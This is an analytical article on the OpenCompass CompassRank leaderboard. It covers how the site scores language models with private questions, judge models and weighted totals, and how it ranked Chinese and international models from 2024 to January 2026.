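# The OpenCompass CompassRank leaderboard and its rankings of Chinese and international language models

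## What CompassRank is and how it scores models

CompassRank is a public website that ranks large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by their scores on sets of test questions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China, runs the site through OpenCompass, its model-testing platform. The site's tables list Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so readers can read them as a measure of the gap between the two groups.

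How well CompassRank's rankings measure models depends on who writes the questions, who grades the answers and how the marks are combined. OpenCompass has changed its method since the site opened in January 2024, and it keeps most of the questions for one of its two main rankings private.

### From a toolkit to a set of rankings

The Shanghai AI Laboratory launched OpenCompass in July 2023, according to *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning* (Liu, 2024), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. OpenCompass began as a toolkit that gives a model thousands of questions, collects the answers and marks them. It had a leaderboard by 5 August 2023, when OpenCompass announced support for GPT-4 in its news log and directed readers to the leaderboard for the results. In September it added the Chinese models Baichuan-2, InternLM-20B and Qwen. The laboratory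 also develops InternLM, so it evaluates its own models, which matters little if anyone can rerun the tests but is more of a concern when the questions are private.

Version 2.0, which the laboratory released on 30 January 2024, split the project into three parts. CompassKit is the software, which at the time supported more than 70 test sets with about 400,000 questions in total. CompassHub is a catalogue where researchers can browse tests and submit their own. CompassRank is the rankings, which version 2.0 also changed. OpenCompass described the new leaderboards as combining open-source tests with "proprietary benchmarks", meaning its own questions.

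Liu also notes that Meta, the American company behind the Llama models, recommended four evaluation tools, and that OpenCompass was the only one from China. Meta was recommending a toolkit that anyone can download and inspect, so its recommendation shouldn't be taken as a reason to trust scores on questions that nobody outside the project can see.

### Two leaderboards

CompassRank publishes an academic leaderboard and an in-house one, and a model's place on one can differ from its place on the other.

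The academic leaderboard uses public test sets, six in the 2026 version, and anyone with the computing power can repeat the evaluation. OpenCompass's *Guide to Reproducing CompassAcademic Leaderboard Results* points to the configuration file behind the current ranking, which users can run after adding a model to it. OpenCompass typically updates the leaderboard every two weeks. It removes models once they are between six months and a year old, and it retires tests on which the best models are close to full marks. It has also posted the models' predictions on these tests, about 4.4 million rows of data, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

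The questions and answers in public tests are on the open web, and developers train models on text from the web. A model trained on a test question may recall the answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination. It inflates scores, and can do so more for one developer than another.

OpenCompass's response is its in-house leaderboard, which uses CompassBench, a set of questions that OpenCompass writes or collects and mostly keeps private. OpenCompass, whose Chinese name is 司南 (Sinan, after an early Chinese compass), also keeps replacing the questions. 司南's *Gemini-3-Pro-Preview登顶,大模型迈入Agent元年丨大语言模型1月最新榜单揭晓* (2026), the announcement of the January 2026 ranking, lists three sources of new material: questions from real users of CompassArena, OpenCompass's arena for comparing models; problems from recent programming contests; and recent, difficult questions in academic subjects.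 A model can't have memorised contest problems written after its training ended.

However, outsiders, including the companies whose models are tested, can't rerun the questions to check whether a model deserved a higher score or whether a two-point gap is real.

Private questions also become less private with use. To test a model that a company sells through an API (a connection that lets outside programs send requests and receive answers), OpenCompass has to send its questions to a server that the company or a reseller controls. A developer that kept those questions could train on them before the next round. The risk is theoretical, and the steady supply of new questions is the natural defence against it.

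### How OpenCompass scored answers in August 2024

*CompassBench 介绍* (2024), OpenCompass' introduction to the question set, sets out the rules for the August 2024 ranking. The test covers seven abilities and is graded in two ways. Objective evaluation compares an answer with a known correct one. For open-ended answers, subjective evaluation uses a second language model, called the judge model, to compare the answer with a reference answer.

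| Ability | What the questions cover | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Extracting information, summarising, dialogue, creative writing | Subjective |
| Reasoning | Logic, common sense, reading tables | Subjective |
| Knowledge | Science, engineering, humanities and social sciences | Objective |
| Mathematics | Calculation, secondary-school and university problems | Objective |
| Code | Writing, completing, commenting and rewriting code; questions on computing | Both |
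| Instruction following | Obeying complex instructions across different tasks | Subjective |
| Agent | Using software tools and a code interpreter | Objective |

Scores for four of the seven abilities therefore depended at least partly on a judge model. Surprisingly, these included reasoning. Many logic puzzles have a single right answer, but OpenCompass graded reasoning by comparison, so a well-presented but wrong argument could beat a correct one.

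For objective questions, OpenCompass gives the model no worked examples and asks it to reason step by step before answering. The prompt also prescribes a format for the final answer so that a program can extract it and check it against the answer key. If the model ignores the format and the program can't extract an answer, the model gets no credit, even if its reply contains the right answer.

This strictness is defensible, since software that depends on a model's output will also fail if the output is in the wrong format. But it means that a mathematics score partly measures how well a model follows formatting instructions, so two models that are equally good at mathematics can get different scores. OpenCompass says it has put considerable work into the extraction step, and in April 2025 it added a more lenient procedure to its software. The platform's technical paper, *OpenCompass* (Cao,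 Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026), describes this procedure as a "cascade" in which a program marks all the answers and a judge model then rechecks those marked wrong. It is unclear whether the in-house leaderboard now uses it.

Open-ended questions need a different procedure. The judge model receives the user's question, two responses with the labels A and B, and a checklist of things to look for in an answer to that particular question. Its instructions tell it to use the checklist as a guide without confining itself to it. The judge must first write an analysis of each response, then list where the two are equally good, where A is better and where B is better. Only after that does it choose a grade:

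- A++: A is much better than B.
- A+: A is slightly better.
- A=B: the two are of equal quality.
- B+: B is slightly better.
- B++: B is much better.

The judge compares the tested model's response with a reference answer, and the model's score is its win rate against the reference. The judge is told to use the tie "sparingly". This helps separate models with similar scores, but it also pushes the judge to pick a winner when the difference may only be a matter of taste.

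Cao and colleagues report that, for subjective tasks, the platform uses the output of a leading closed model as the reference. A closed model is one whose developer doesn't release its trained parameters. A language score of this kind therefore measures how a model performs relative to one particular model. If OpenCompass replaces that reference model with a stronger one, every model's score can fall even though none has got worse.

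The choice of judge also matters, because two judge models can disagree about the same pair of answers. OpenCompass did not name its judge in the August 2024 introduction. It publishes its own judge models, called CompassJudger, in four sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, but that doesn't establish that one of them graded the in-house test.

### The objection to secret questions

OpenCompass writes the questions, keeps them private, marks the answers and trains a competing model, so readers of its ranking have to place a good deal of trust in it. In response, it promised to publish sample questions and its evaluation rules from July 2024, so that outsiders could understand how the in-house ranking works. The rules take the form of the configuration files that its software runs on.

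This lets readers see the judge's exact instructions and object to them, and lets developers check that their models format answers in a way the program will recognise. But readers can't recompute a score. OpenCompass states that the real mathematics and agent questions are of the same types as the samples but are different questions. Nobody outside OpenCompass can check how many entries in the answer key are wrong, or whether the mix of subjects suits some models better than others.

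The mix of subjects affects any comparison between Chinese and foreign models, as a sample question from January 2026 illustrates. The question is about adjustment, which in surveying means reconciling more measurements than a problem strictly needs. It describes 18 observations, 9 of them necessary, with 9 parameters and 2 constraints on those parameters, and asks, among other things, how many general condition equations one method requires. The answer is 18 − 9 + 9 − 2 = 16. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered correctly, using a formula that it attributed to a standard Chinese textbook. Grok 4.1, from the American company xAI, answered 7.

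The question is fair in that it is in English and has a definite answer. But its names and categories seem to follow Chinese textbook usage, which would give an advantage to a model trained on more Chinese textbooks. One question can't show that the whole test favors such models, and an outsider can't count how many others are like it.

### The weights of January 2026

By January 2026 the seven abilities had become six. Instruction following no longer had a score of its own, and tool use had taken the place of the agent category. 司南 gives mathematics and tool use a weight of 2/8 each and the other four abilities 1/8 each:

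Total = (language + reasoning + knowledge + code + 2 × mathematics + 2 × tool use) / 8

If two models have identical scores except that one leads by 8 points in tool use, its total is 8 × 2/8 = 2 points higher. An 8-point lead in language would add only 8 × 1/8 = 1 point. With equal weights, either lead would add about 1.3 points.

Mathematics and tool use thus make up half of the total. A model that leads by 4 points in both ties with a rival that leads by 4 points in each of language, reasoning, knowledge and code. Someone who wants a model for drafting letters might reasonably prefer the rival, and the scores for each ability, which CompassRank also publishes, would help them find it better than the total would.

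OpenCompass still chooses objective or subjective grading according to the task, so the total can also add percentages of correct answers to win rates against a reference. The formula treats points from the two measures as equal in value, though it isn't obvious that they are.

In the January 2026 round, OpenCompass also ran every test four times and averaged the results. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. If the runs are independent, averaging four of them halves the typical error from this randomness. It doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions, because all four runs use the same ones.

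One sample mathematics question shows how strict objective grading can be. It asks for the probability that five cards from a 52-card pack contain more suits than ranks. A full house (three cards of one rank and two of another) always qualifies because it has two ranks and at least three suits. The correct answer is 223/8330, or about 2.7%.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro listed the possible patterns of ranks, counted the qualifying hands in each and got 69,576 hands out of 2,598,960, which reduces to the correct fraction. Ring-1T, an open-weight model (one that others can download and run) from the Chinese company Ant Group, answered 79/1190, about 6.6%. It correctly counted 685,464 hands that contain all four suits, then tried to subtract those with four or five different ranks. For the hands with four ranks, it subtracted 205,920 instead of 308,880. OpenCompass also attributes the error to double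 counting. Ring-1T did count some hands twice, but that mistake cancels out later, so the wrong subtraction accounts for the entire error.

A human examiner might give Ring-1T most of the marks for this, but objective evaluation gives none because it compares only the final fraction with the answer key. The announcement prints just one of each model's four replies, so the example doesn't show how either model did across all its attempts. A model that solved the problem three times out of four would earn three quarters of the credit.

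### Who can enter, and how a model can lose points unfairly

The in-house leaderboard accepts open-weight models and commercial models that the public can use through an API. Developers can't submit internal versions still in development, so the rankings lag behind what laboratories have built but not released. Developers apply by email by the 25th of the month, although the ranking now comes out every three months. The January 2026 round covered 26 models.

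Results are public by default, so a company that applies can't count on withholding a score it dislikes, as it can when it tests its own model. The rule has less effect on companies that never apply, although OpenCompass can test any model on public sale without an application.

OpenCompass buys its API access on the open market, in some cases from resellers such as SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that hosts other developers' models. Buying as an ordinary customer makes it harder for a developer to supply a version specially tuned for the test. It also exposes the test to problems that ordinary customers face, such as unstable services and filters for sensitive words, which OpenCompass warns may leave some questions unanswered.

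If OpenCompass treats a missing answer as it treated an unreadable one in 2024, the model gets no points for it, even if it could have solved the question. A filter that blocked 4% of the tool-use questions could then lower a model's tool-use score by up to 4 points and its total by up to 1 point. The filter may be part of the service rather than the model, so an open-weight model could score higher on OpenCompass's own computers than through a company's API. The announcement doesn't list the affected services or the number of lost answers, so readers can't correct for them when two models finish a point apart.

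## The first ranking, January 2024: GPT-4 Turbo ahead of GLM-4, Qwen-Max and Ernie Bot 4.0

OpenCompass published its first CompassRank results with version 2.0 on 30 January 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo came first with 61.8 out of 100. Three Chinese models scored just below it: Zhipu AI's GLM-4, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Baidu's Ernie Bot 4.0.

Liu, who reported the result for Yicai the next day, didn't give scores for the three Chinese models or rank them against each other, so it is unclear how many points "just below" means. Liu also didn't specify whether the score of 61.8 came from the in-house leaderboard or the academic one, or how much each ability counted.

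Liu also doesn't give a rank for Anthropic's Claude, the laboratory's own InternLM2, DeepSeek, Baichuan or the open-weight Qwen models, which are separate from Qwen-Max. The laboratory said it hadn't covered every developer and would evaluate more new models next time. Liu doesn't name the developers the laboratory left out, so a model missing from the article may have scored low or not been tested.

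The laboratory described GPT-4 Turbo's score of 61.8 as just above a pass and concluded that chatbots had a lot of room to improve. They did, but the score is weak evidence for it, because a pass mark is informative only if someone has matched the exam's difficulty to what a passing candidate should know. The same model could have scored 40 on harder questions. The order of the models is more informative than their scores.

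### Why a small gap in the total was misleading

Chen Kai, a scientist at the laboratory, warned Liu that the close scores did not mean equal ability, because the total combined many abilities. Chen said Chinese models were close to GPT-4 Turbo in knowledge and language but still had a long way to go in reasoning.

An invented example shows how an average can conceal this. Suppose a test covers four abilities and gives them equal weight:

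| Ability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 64 | 68 |
| Knowledge | 62 | 66 |
| Code | 60 | 62 |
| Reasoning | 60 | 42 |
| Average | 61.5 | 59.5 |

Model B scores 18 points lower in reasoning, but its small leads elsewhere add up to 10 points. Averaged over four abilities, the remaining 8-point gap lowers its overall score by only 2 points.

*ChatGLM* (2024), the technical report by GLM-4's developers, gives real figures that show a milder version of the same effect. They come from AlignBench, a set of 683 questions in Chinese, where GPT-4 marks each answer out of 10 with the help of a reference answer. The scores below are for the January 2024 version of GLM-4 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

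| Category | GLM-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.20 | 7.85 |
| Logic | 7.20 | 7.66 |
| Basic language tasks | 7.60 | 7.90 |
| Understanding of Chinese | 8.19 | 7.22 |
| Open questions | 8.45 | 8.24 |
| Writing | 7.88 | 8.53 |
| Role play | 8.05 | 8.46 |
| Professional knowledge | 8.56 | 7.95 |
| Total | 7.66 | 7.90 |

GLM-4 scored 0.24 points below GPT-4 Turbo in total. It was well behind in mathematics and logic, and well ahead in professional knowledge and Chinese comprehension. That mostly fits Chen's description, which doesn't explain why GLM-4 was as far behind in writing as in mathematics.

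The totals match a formula that gives half the weight to mathematics and logic together and half to the other six categories. If all eight categories counted equally, GPT-4 Turbo's lead over GLM-4 would shrink from 0.24 to under 0.1.

By May 2024, a newer version of GLM-4 had matched the April version of GPT-4 Turbo, with both scoring 8.00. It still trailed in mathematics, 7.89 to 8.32, and its developers wrote that most of the remaining gap was there. These comparisons are rough because each category has only about 85 questions on average, and GPT-4, as the judge, may score answers from its own family of models too highly.

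Lin Dahua, another scientist at the laboratory, told Liu why the weakness mattered: a model's capacity for complex reasoning determines how reliable it is. Lin's examples were company financial statements and technical documents from industry, where poor calculation and analysis would rule a model out. Many Chinese chatbots, Lin said, only handled customer service and casual chat, where talking nonsense has no adverse effect. (That is too generous to the chatbots. A customer who acts on an invented refund policy can lose money.)

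Lin's point is stronger for long tasks, because errors accumulate. Suppose an analysis takes ten steps, every step has to be right, and mistakes occur independently. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish correctly about 60% of the time, compared with only about 20% for a model that gets each step right 85% of the time. A modest difference in accuracy on single questions can therefore determine whether a financial tool is usable.

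### What Yicai made of the result

Chen had compared Chinese models with GPT-4 Turbo, but Yicai's headline described them in general as "still weak in complex reasoning". Liu's opening sentence is closer to what Chen said, since it also describes the models as competitive in knowledge and language, especially in Chinese.

The article's judgements come from Chen, Lin or the laboratory, and Liu quotes no outside expert and nobody from Zhipu, Alibaba or Baidu. Liu prints no scores by ability, so Chen's statement is the article's only evidence of how large the gap in reasoning was. Liu also doesn't mention that the laboratory develops a competing model.

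Chinese companies were claiming to have caught up with GPT-4, and the laboratory could easily have presented its ranking as support. When Baidu launched Ernie Bot 4.0 in October 2023, its chief executive, Robin Li, declared it "on par with GPT-4", according to ChinaTalk's *Is the Hottest Model in China Any Good?* (2024). In February 2024 the Chinese AI company SenseTime called its SenseChat V4 comparable to GPT-4. Ernie Bot's place just below GPT-4 Turbo would have helped Baidu's case, but Chen told a business newspaper not to read the table that way.

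Results from SuperCLUE, another Chinese test, gave Chen's caution some support. GPT-4 Turbo led both Ernie Bot 4.0 and Baichuan 3 by more than 4 points in April 2024, according to ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*. SuperCLUE uses questions and answers in Chinese, which should favor Chinese models, so language is unlikely to explain GPT-4 Turbo's lead.

The headline also made the weakness seem more specific to Chinese models than it was. In June 2024 OpenCompass gave China's college entrance exam to seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and one from the French company Mistral AI. All seven failed the mathematics paper, as Liu (2024) reported in *Chat GPT-4o, Six Other AI Chatbots Flunk China’s College Entrance Math Test*, but they did relatively well in Chinese and English.

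### Tsinghua's SuperBench

In spring 2024, Tsinghua University released its own comparison of 14 models, SuperBench, which its Basic Model Research Centre ran with the state-backed Zhongguancun Laboratory. Foreign models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 led in several abilities, including semantic comprehension, coding and following instructions, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu and Zhipu AI’s large language models top Chinese generative AI rankings*. The researchers found "obvious gaps" between Chinese models and the best foreign ones in writing code and operating in real-world environments. Ernie Bot 4.0 and GLM-4 were the best of the Chinese models.

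Chinese models did better on tasks in Chinese. The technology news site tech360.tv lists the top four in that category as Moonshot AI's Kimi, Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen 2.1, GLM-4 and Ernie Bot 4.0, but puts GPT-4 first for reasoning in Chinese. If that is right, the results fit the pattern Chen described in January, even when all the questions are in Chinese.

*清华大模型报告* (2024) gave a very different impression of the same test, presenting SuperBench as a triumph for Ernie Bot 4.0. It was published by Huanqiu, the website of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*. The article reported that Baidu's model tied with Claude 3 for first place in mathematics, while the GPT-4 models came fourth and fifth. It also reported that Ernie Bot had the top safety score, 89.1, and led the GPT-4 models by more than a point in understanding Chinese.

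Huanqiu's article reads like an advertisement. It moves from the test results to Baidu's 200 million users and reports no weaknesses in Ernie Bot. It also puts Ernie Bot far ahead in Chinese reasoning, which conflicts with tech360.tv's account unless Huanqiu was comparing it only with other Chinese models. But the mathematics result is specific, and it counts against applying Chen's claim to every Chinese model. Baidu's model may have been strong in mathematics while most other Chinese models were not. If so, a statement about "Chinese models" as a group would hide that difference, just as a total score hides differences between skills.

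Tsinghua also had a conflict of interest. Tang Jie belongs to the centre that ran SuperBench, and his 2024 slides present the GLM models as his team's work. Zhipu itself grew out of research at the university. GLM-4's place near the top of the Chinese models therefore deserves some caution. In the same slides, though, Tang describes ChatGPT and GPT-4 as evidence of a generational gap in "our" research on large models, so he wasn't claiming parity.

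### The Hong Kong tests

The University of Hong Kong's business school, which hadn't built any of the models it tested, compared them separately in Chinese and English. In *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Li and Miao found that Ernie Bot 4 performed best in Chinese and that GPT-4 Turbo had a clear advantage in English. Both people and language models judged the responses. The tests included answering questions, summarising, translating, reasoning and role play, as well as specialist knowledge and safety.

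The Chinese result puts Baidu's model ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, whereas OpenCompass ranked GPT-4 Turbo higher. Many of these tasks test the use of language, where Chen had already said that Chinese models were competitive. Two valid tests can rank the same models differently if one has more summarising and less mathematics.

The choice of models also limited the Chinese comparison. Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were missing because the researchers tested only models they could reach through an API, according to HKU Business School's January report, *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* (2024). Meta's Llama 2 was included only as a small version that Baidu had adapted for Chinese. Ernie Bot therefore ranked first among 14 models that included OpenAI's but none from Anthropic or Google.

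The researchers raised the number of models to 16 for the English test in February, adding Claude 2 and the full-size Llama 2, according to HKU Business School's *英文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* (2024). Seven of the 16 models were foreign and nine were Chinese.

Neither test covered GLM-4. HKU Business School's *General LLMs* (2024) instead lists Zhipu's ChatGLM3-6B, an older model with only 6 billion parameters, so Zhipu's rankings there and on CompassRank are for two very different systems. Baichuan's entry was also small, with 13 billion parameters. The test did include Alibaba's Qwen-Max, so the comparison with CompassRank is fairer for Alibaba and Baidu.

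Which of the three Chinese companies was ahead in early 2024 depended on the test. Baidu led in Hong Kong's Chinese ranking, and Baidu and Zhipu led the Chinese entries on SuperBench. *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024), which groups questions by what users want to do, puts Qwen-Max level with Claude 3 in the group behind GPT-4, with GLM-4 and Ernie Bot 4 a step lower. GPT-4's lead there is partly due to the design, which used its own earlier answers as the reference and assigned them 8 points, but this doesn't explain why Qwen-Max beat GLM-4 and Ernie Bot 4. 司南 reported that Alibaba and Zhipu both still had models in CompassRank's top ten in January 2026.

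### A developer that ranks its competitors

The Shanghai AI Laboratory released InternLM2 less than two weeks before it ranked other developers' models. On 17 January 2024 OpenCompass announced in its news log that its software could test InternLM2, and praised the model's "extremely strong performance". Chen and Lin, who explained the ranking to Yicai, are among the many co-authors of *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024). SenseTime, which sells its own models, is one of the institutions behind that report.

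This overlap can affect a ranking even if nobody cheats. People who think multi-step reasoning is important will train their model to do it and write test questions about it. They may know which types of question are coming even if they never see the questions. Their model may also produce answers in the format the marking program expects, because the same colleagues designed the model and the program.

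InternLM2, the laboratory's own model, wasn't among the four leading models that Liu named. This is only mildly reassuring, because its largest version had 20 billion parameters and few people would have believed a ranking that placed it above GPT-4 Turbo. Favouritism would be more tempting, and harder to notice, among open-weight models of similar size, where a point or two can decide who leads. Nobody can check for it there without InternLM2's score and those of its closest rivals.

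In Liu's article, neither Chen nor Lin addresses the conflict. Baichuan, a direct competitor, had trusted the software enough to adopt it in September 2023 to evaluate its Baichuan 2 models. But neither Baichuan's use of the software nor Meta's recommendation is evidence about the private questions.

The first ranking also appeared about five months before OpenCompass had promised to start publishing its marking rules. The college entrance exam test in June handled the conflict of interest better in one respect, because China's exam authorities had written the questions. But the laboratory entered its own model, and OpenCompass still ran the test. Handing the private questions to an outside group, at least for the rounds that include InternLM, would address the conflict more directly.

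## The periodic releases from 2024 to January 2026

OpenCompass kept publishing in-house rankings after the first release. An Alibaba model ranked first in September 2024, and a Google model ranked first in January 2026.

| Release | Models tested | First place | Best Chinese model | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Not given | GPT-4 Turbo | GLM-4, Qwen-Max or Ernie Bot 4.0 | Not given |
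| September 2024 | Not given | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Claude 3.5, below first |
| January 2026 | 26 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | In the top ten, exact place not given | Claude Opus 4.5, place not given |

The January 2024 row may belong to the academic leaderboard. 司南 refers to another list, from October 2025, and OpenCompass wrote rules for another in August 2024. That last list may be the one Alibaba calls the September update.

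### September 2024: an open-weight model in first place

Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen 2.5 tops OpenCompass LLM Leaderboard in its September update* reports that the company's own Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct came first on the September list, ahead of Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. It lists the same seven abilities that OpenCompass had set out for August, so the list almost certainly came from the in-house leaderboard. According to Alibaba, OpenCompass called Qwen2.5 its first open-source champion.

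An open-weight model with 72 billion parameters had now beaten commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, eight months after the best Chinese models had trailed GPT-4 Turbo. It also scored 77 in mathematics, where GLM-4 had been well behind GPT-4 Turbo in the spring.

The size of Qwen2.5's lead is much less clear. Alibaba Cloud gives Qwen2.5 scores of 74.2 in coding and 77 in mathematics, but doesn't specify what the scores of 72.1 for Claude 3.5 and 70.6 for GPT-4o are for. If they are for coding, Qwen2.5 led Claude 3.5 by 2.1 points and GPT-4o by 3.6. If they are for mathematics, it led by 4.9 and 6.4. If they are overall totals, the margin is unknown, because Alibaba Cloud doesn't give a total for Qwen2.5.

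Alibaba also doesn't mention o1-preview, which OpenAI released that month and had trained to reason at length before answering. If OpenCompass hadn't yet tested o1-preview, Qwen2.5 ranked first without being compared with one of its strongest competitors in mathematics. The claim to first place is probably accurate, since anyone could have checked it against the public ranking.

### DeepSeek in 2025

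DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. OpenCompass announced on 28 February that its software could test the R1 series, but this does not show where R1 would have ranked.

It is therefore unclear whether DeepSeek's models changed the order during 2025. By January 2026, the top ten included DeepSeek-V3.2, but also models from at least three other Chinese companies.

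### January 2026: Gemini first, four Chinese models in the top ten

Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest total score of the 26 models in OpenCompass's January 2026 ranking. DeepSeek-V3.2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max finished in the top ten. iFlytek's Spark X1.5 and Tencent's HY 2.0 Think followed closely.

司南 published the scores in charts and on the CompassRank site. Its written commentary gives no totals and doesn't rank the four Chinese models against each other. But it places Gemini first and all four in the top ten, so the best of them ranked between second and seventh.

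The Chinese model could also have ranked as high as second, ahead of every OpenAI and Anthropic model on the list. If it was seventh, five models were between it and Gemini. "In the top ten" covers both outcomes, so it is a poor measure of the distance between Chinese and American models.

司南 lists Claude Opus 4.5 among the new entries, in a "Thinking" mode that lets the model reason before it answers, but the commentary also doesn't give its overall place or that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The commentary therefore shows that one Google model beat every Chinese model, but not whether any Chinese model beat OpenAI's or Anthropic's best.

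Three of the four Chinese models that 司南 names in the top ten are open-weight: DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5. The fourth, Qwen3-Max, is closed, although Alibaba had won in 2024 with an open-weight model. All six new open-weight entries came from Chinese companies, while the four new foreign entries (from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI) were closed. The Chinese placings may matter more than Gemini's lead to a company that wants to run a model on its own computers.

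Baidu is less prominent than it was. Two years after Ernie Bot 4.0 came just behind GPT-4 Turbo, 司南 lists ERNIE 5.0 as a new entry but doesn't name it among the models in or just below the top ten. The omission doesn't prove a low score, because 司南 names successful Chinese models only as examples.

The timing of the tests may have helped some Chinese developers. The tested version of Qwen3-Max has the date 23 January 2026 in its name, while the tested version of GPT-5.2 has 11 December 2025. That six-week gap is meaningful because companies release new versions every few months, and a laboratory that has just released a model has an advantage over one that is about to.

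### The claim about tool use

司南 focused mostly on tool use and declared in its headline that large models had entered the first year of the agent. An agent is an AI system that uses other software to carry out a task. In one of the tests, the model goes through several rounds of calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next.

According to OpenCompass (司南), GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Max had caught up with the world's best models in tool-call accuracy and overtaken GPT-5.2, run at its "high" reasoning setting, on several measures. If this is right, it is a real achievement, since tool use counts for a quarter of the total score and companies pay for models that can complete tasks.

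But leading on several measures doesn't mean leading in tool use overall. GPT-5.2 could lose narrowly on a few measures, win by more on the others and still have the higher average. 司南 also doesn't make clear whether all three Chinese models beat GPT-5.2 on each of these measures or a different one did each time.

The second reading would be much less impressive, because it gives the challengers three chances to beat GPT-5.2 on each measure. Suppose GPT-5.2 is better than each challenger, and each has only a 30% chance of beating it on any one measure. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the three beats it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Over four such measures, GPT-5.2 would on average be beaten on between two and three.

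The name "Kimi-K2" is also ambiguous, though this is a smaller problem. The new entries include Kimi-K2.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. The commentary lists Kimi-K2.5 in the top ten but attributes the tool-use result to "Kimi-K2", which may be Kimi-K2.5 or a different model.

GPT-5.2 is also the only foreign model in the comparison. 司南 doesn't mention how Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 did in tool use, even though Gemini ranked first overall. The commentary supports only a partial lead for Chinese models over one American model in tool use, but a reader could easily conclude that they led the world.

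司南 then predicts that commercial competition will depend on how well models handle complex business logic and connect to the physical world. A test of tool calls isn't much evidence for this prediction, though it may be true.

### A "monthly" list that comes out every three months

The January 2026 announcement calls the leaderboard "monthly" in a section heading its results and again when inviting developers to apply. In the notes at the end, however, 司南 says it updates the in-house list every three months, which matches the gap since the previous list in October 2025. In 2024, Alibaba Cloud had called the list "bi-monthly".

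The list stands for a quarter, whereas a monthly list would be out of date within weeks. A company that comes first in January can therefore advertise that ranking as the latest until April, even if a competitor releases a better model in February.

On that schedule, new lists would have followed in April, July and October 2026. OpenCompass's news log, which runs to 30 September 2026, has no entries for them. But the log mostly covers software and has no entry for the January ranking either, so the missing entries don't show that the rankings stopped. The January list is the newest with a known winner, and it is too old to show which country's models lead today.

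### Why the scores don't form a trend line

Plotting the best Chinese score from each release as a line would be misleading, because the same model can score differently in different releases. GPT-4 Turbo scored 61.8 in January 2024. *Alibaba Cloud Upgrades Tongyi Qianwen to Take on GPT-4 Turbo*, a Yicai report by Chen Yangyuan (2024), gives its May score as 50.

GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by almost a fifth in just over three months, probably because OpenCompass had made the questions harder or because the two scores come from different lists. The model almost certainly didn't lose that much ability. On AlignBench's fixed questions, the April 2024 version scored slightly higher than the one from November 2023.

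The test needs new questions to stay private and difficult, but they change what a given score means. A model that scores 60 on one set and then 60 on a harder one has improved, though a chart of its scores would show no change.

The abilities and their weights changed too, so a chart of total scores could show progress even if the model had not changed. For example, a model that scores 80 in mathematics and tool use, 70 in language and knowledge, and 60 in reasoning and code would total 70 with equal weights. With the January 2026 weights, which count mathematics and tool use double, it would total 72.5.

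Ranks avoid some of these problems because every model on a list takes the same test, but they depend on which other models are included. At least 16 of the 26 models in January 2026 were new since October, so a model that came fifth in October could have dropped as low as 21st without getting any worse.

Exam boards deal with this by giving some of the same questions to different year groups. OpenCompass could do something similar by testing a few old models on every new set of questions. If those models averaged 66 points in October and 60 in January, the January questions would be about 6 points harder, and adding 6 points to the January scores would make the two lists roughly comparable. This would work only if the old models stayed the same, which is easier to guarantee for open-weight models than for models a company can change behind an API.

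Such a link may be possible between the October 2025 and January 2026 lists, since up to ten models could have been on both. Linking 2024 to 2026 is much harder, because developers withdraw old models and OpenCompass keeps changing the test.

### One launch, three results

A model's placing can change considerably when news outlets report it. When Alibaba launched Tongyi Qianwen 2.5 on 9 May 2024, three outlets gave three different accounts of how the model compared with OpenAI's.

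| Outlet | Result | Test named | Date of test | Abilities named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yicai | Level with GPT-4 Turbo, both on 50 | OpenCompass, no list | None | None for the score |
| NBC San Diego | Ahead of GPT-4 in some abilities, behind in others | OpenCompass, no list | March | Language, creation, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics |
| China Daily | Ahead of GPT-4 Turbo | None | None | None for the overall claim |

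Chen Yangyuan reported the tie, citing Alibaba, which also said that no other Chinese model had reached such a score. The next day, Fan (2024) wrote in the China Daily article *Alibaba Cloud unveils latest version of LLM* that Alibaba claimed to have surpassed GPT-4 Turbo. Fan names no ranking that would support this. On Chinese-language tasks, however, Chen made the stronger claim, writing that the model surpassed GPT-4, while Fan wrote that it was catching up.

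NBC San Diego had the most useful report because it broke the results down by ability. The model did better than GPT-4 in language and creation and worse in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The laboratory's Chen Kai had given a similar assessment in January, but had put Chinese models near GPT-4 Turbo in knowledge.

However, NBC San Diego attributes these results to an OpenCompass analysis from March, two months before Alibaba released the model. Either OpenCompass had early access or, more likely, the results were for an older Alibaba model. NBC San Diego also calls the new model "Qwen2.5", the name of the open-weight family that Alibaba released in September. Readers looking up Qwen2.5's OpenCompass results can therefore find it behind GPT-4 in mathematics in the spring and ahead of GPT-4o in the autumn, without realising that these are different models.

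The origin of the score of 50 is also unclear. Alibaba announced it on launch day, so somebody had tested the model before its public release. OpenCompass may have done so if it did not yet have its rule against unreleased models, or Alibaba may have run OpenCompass's free software itself on public tests. "Scored 50 on OpenCompass" would be accurate either way, but only a test by OpenCompass would be independent of Alibaba.

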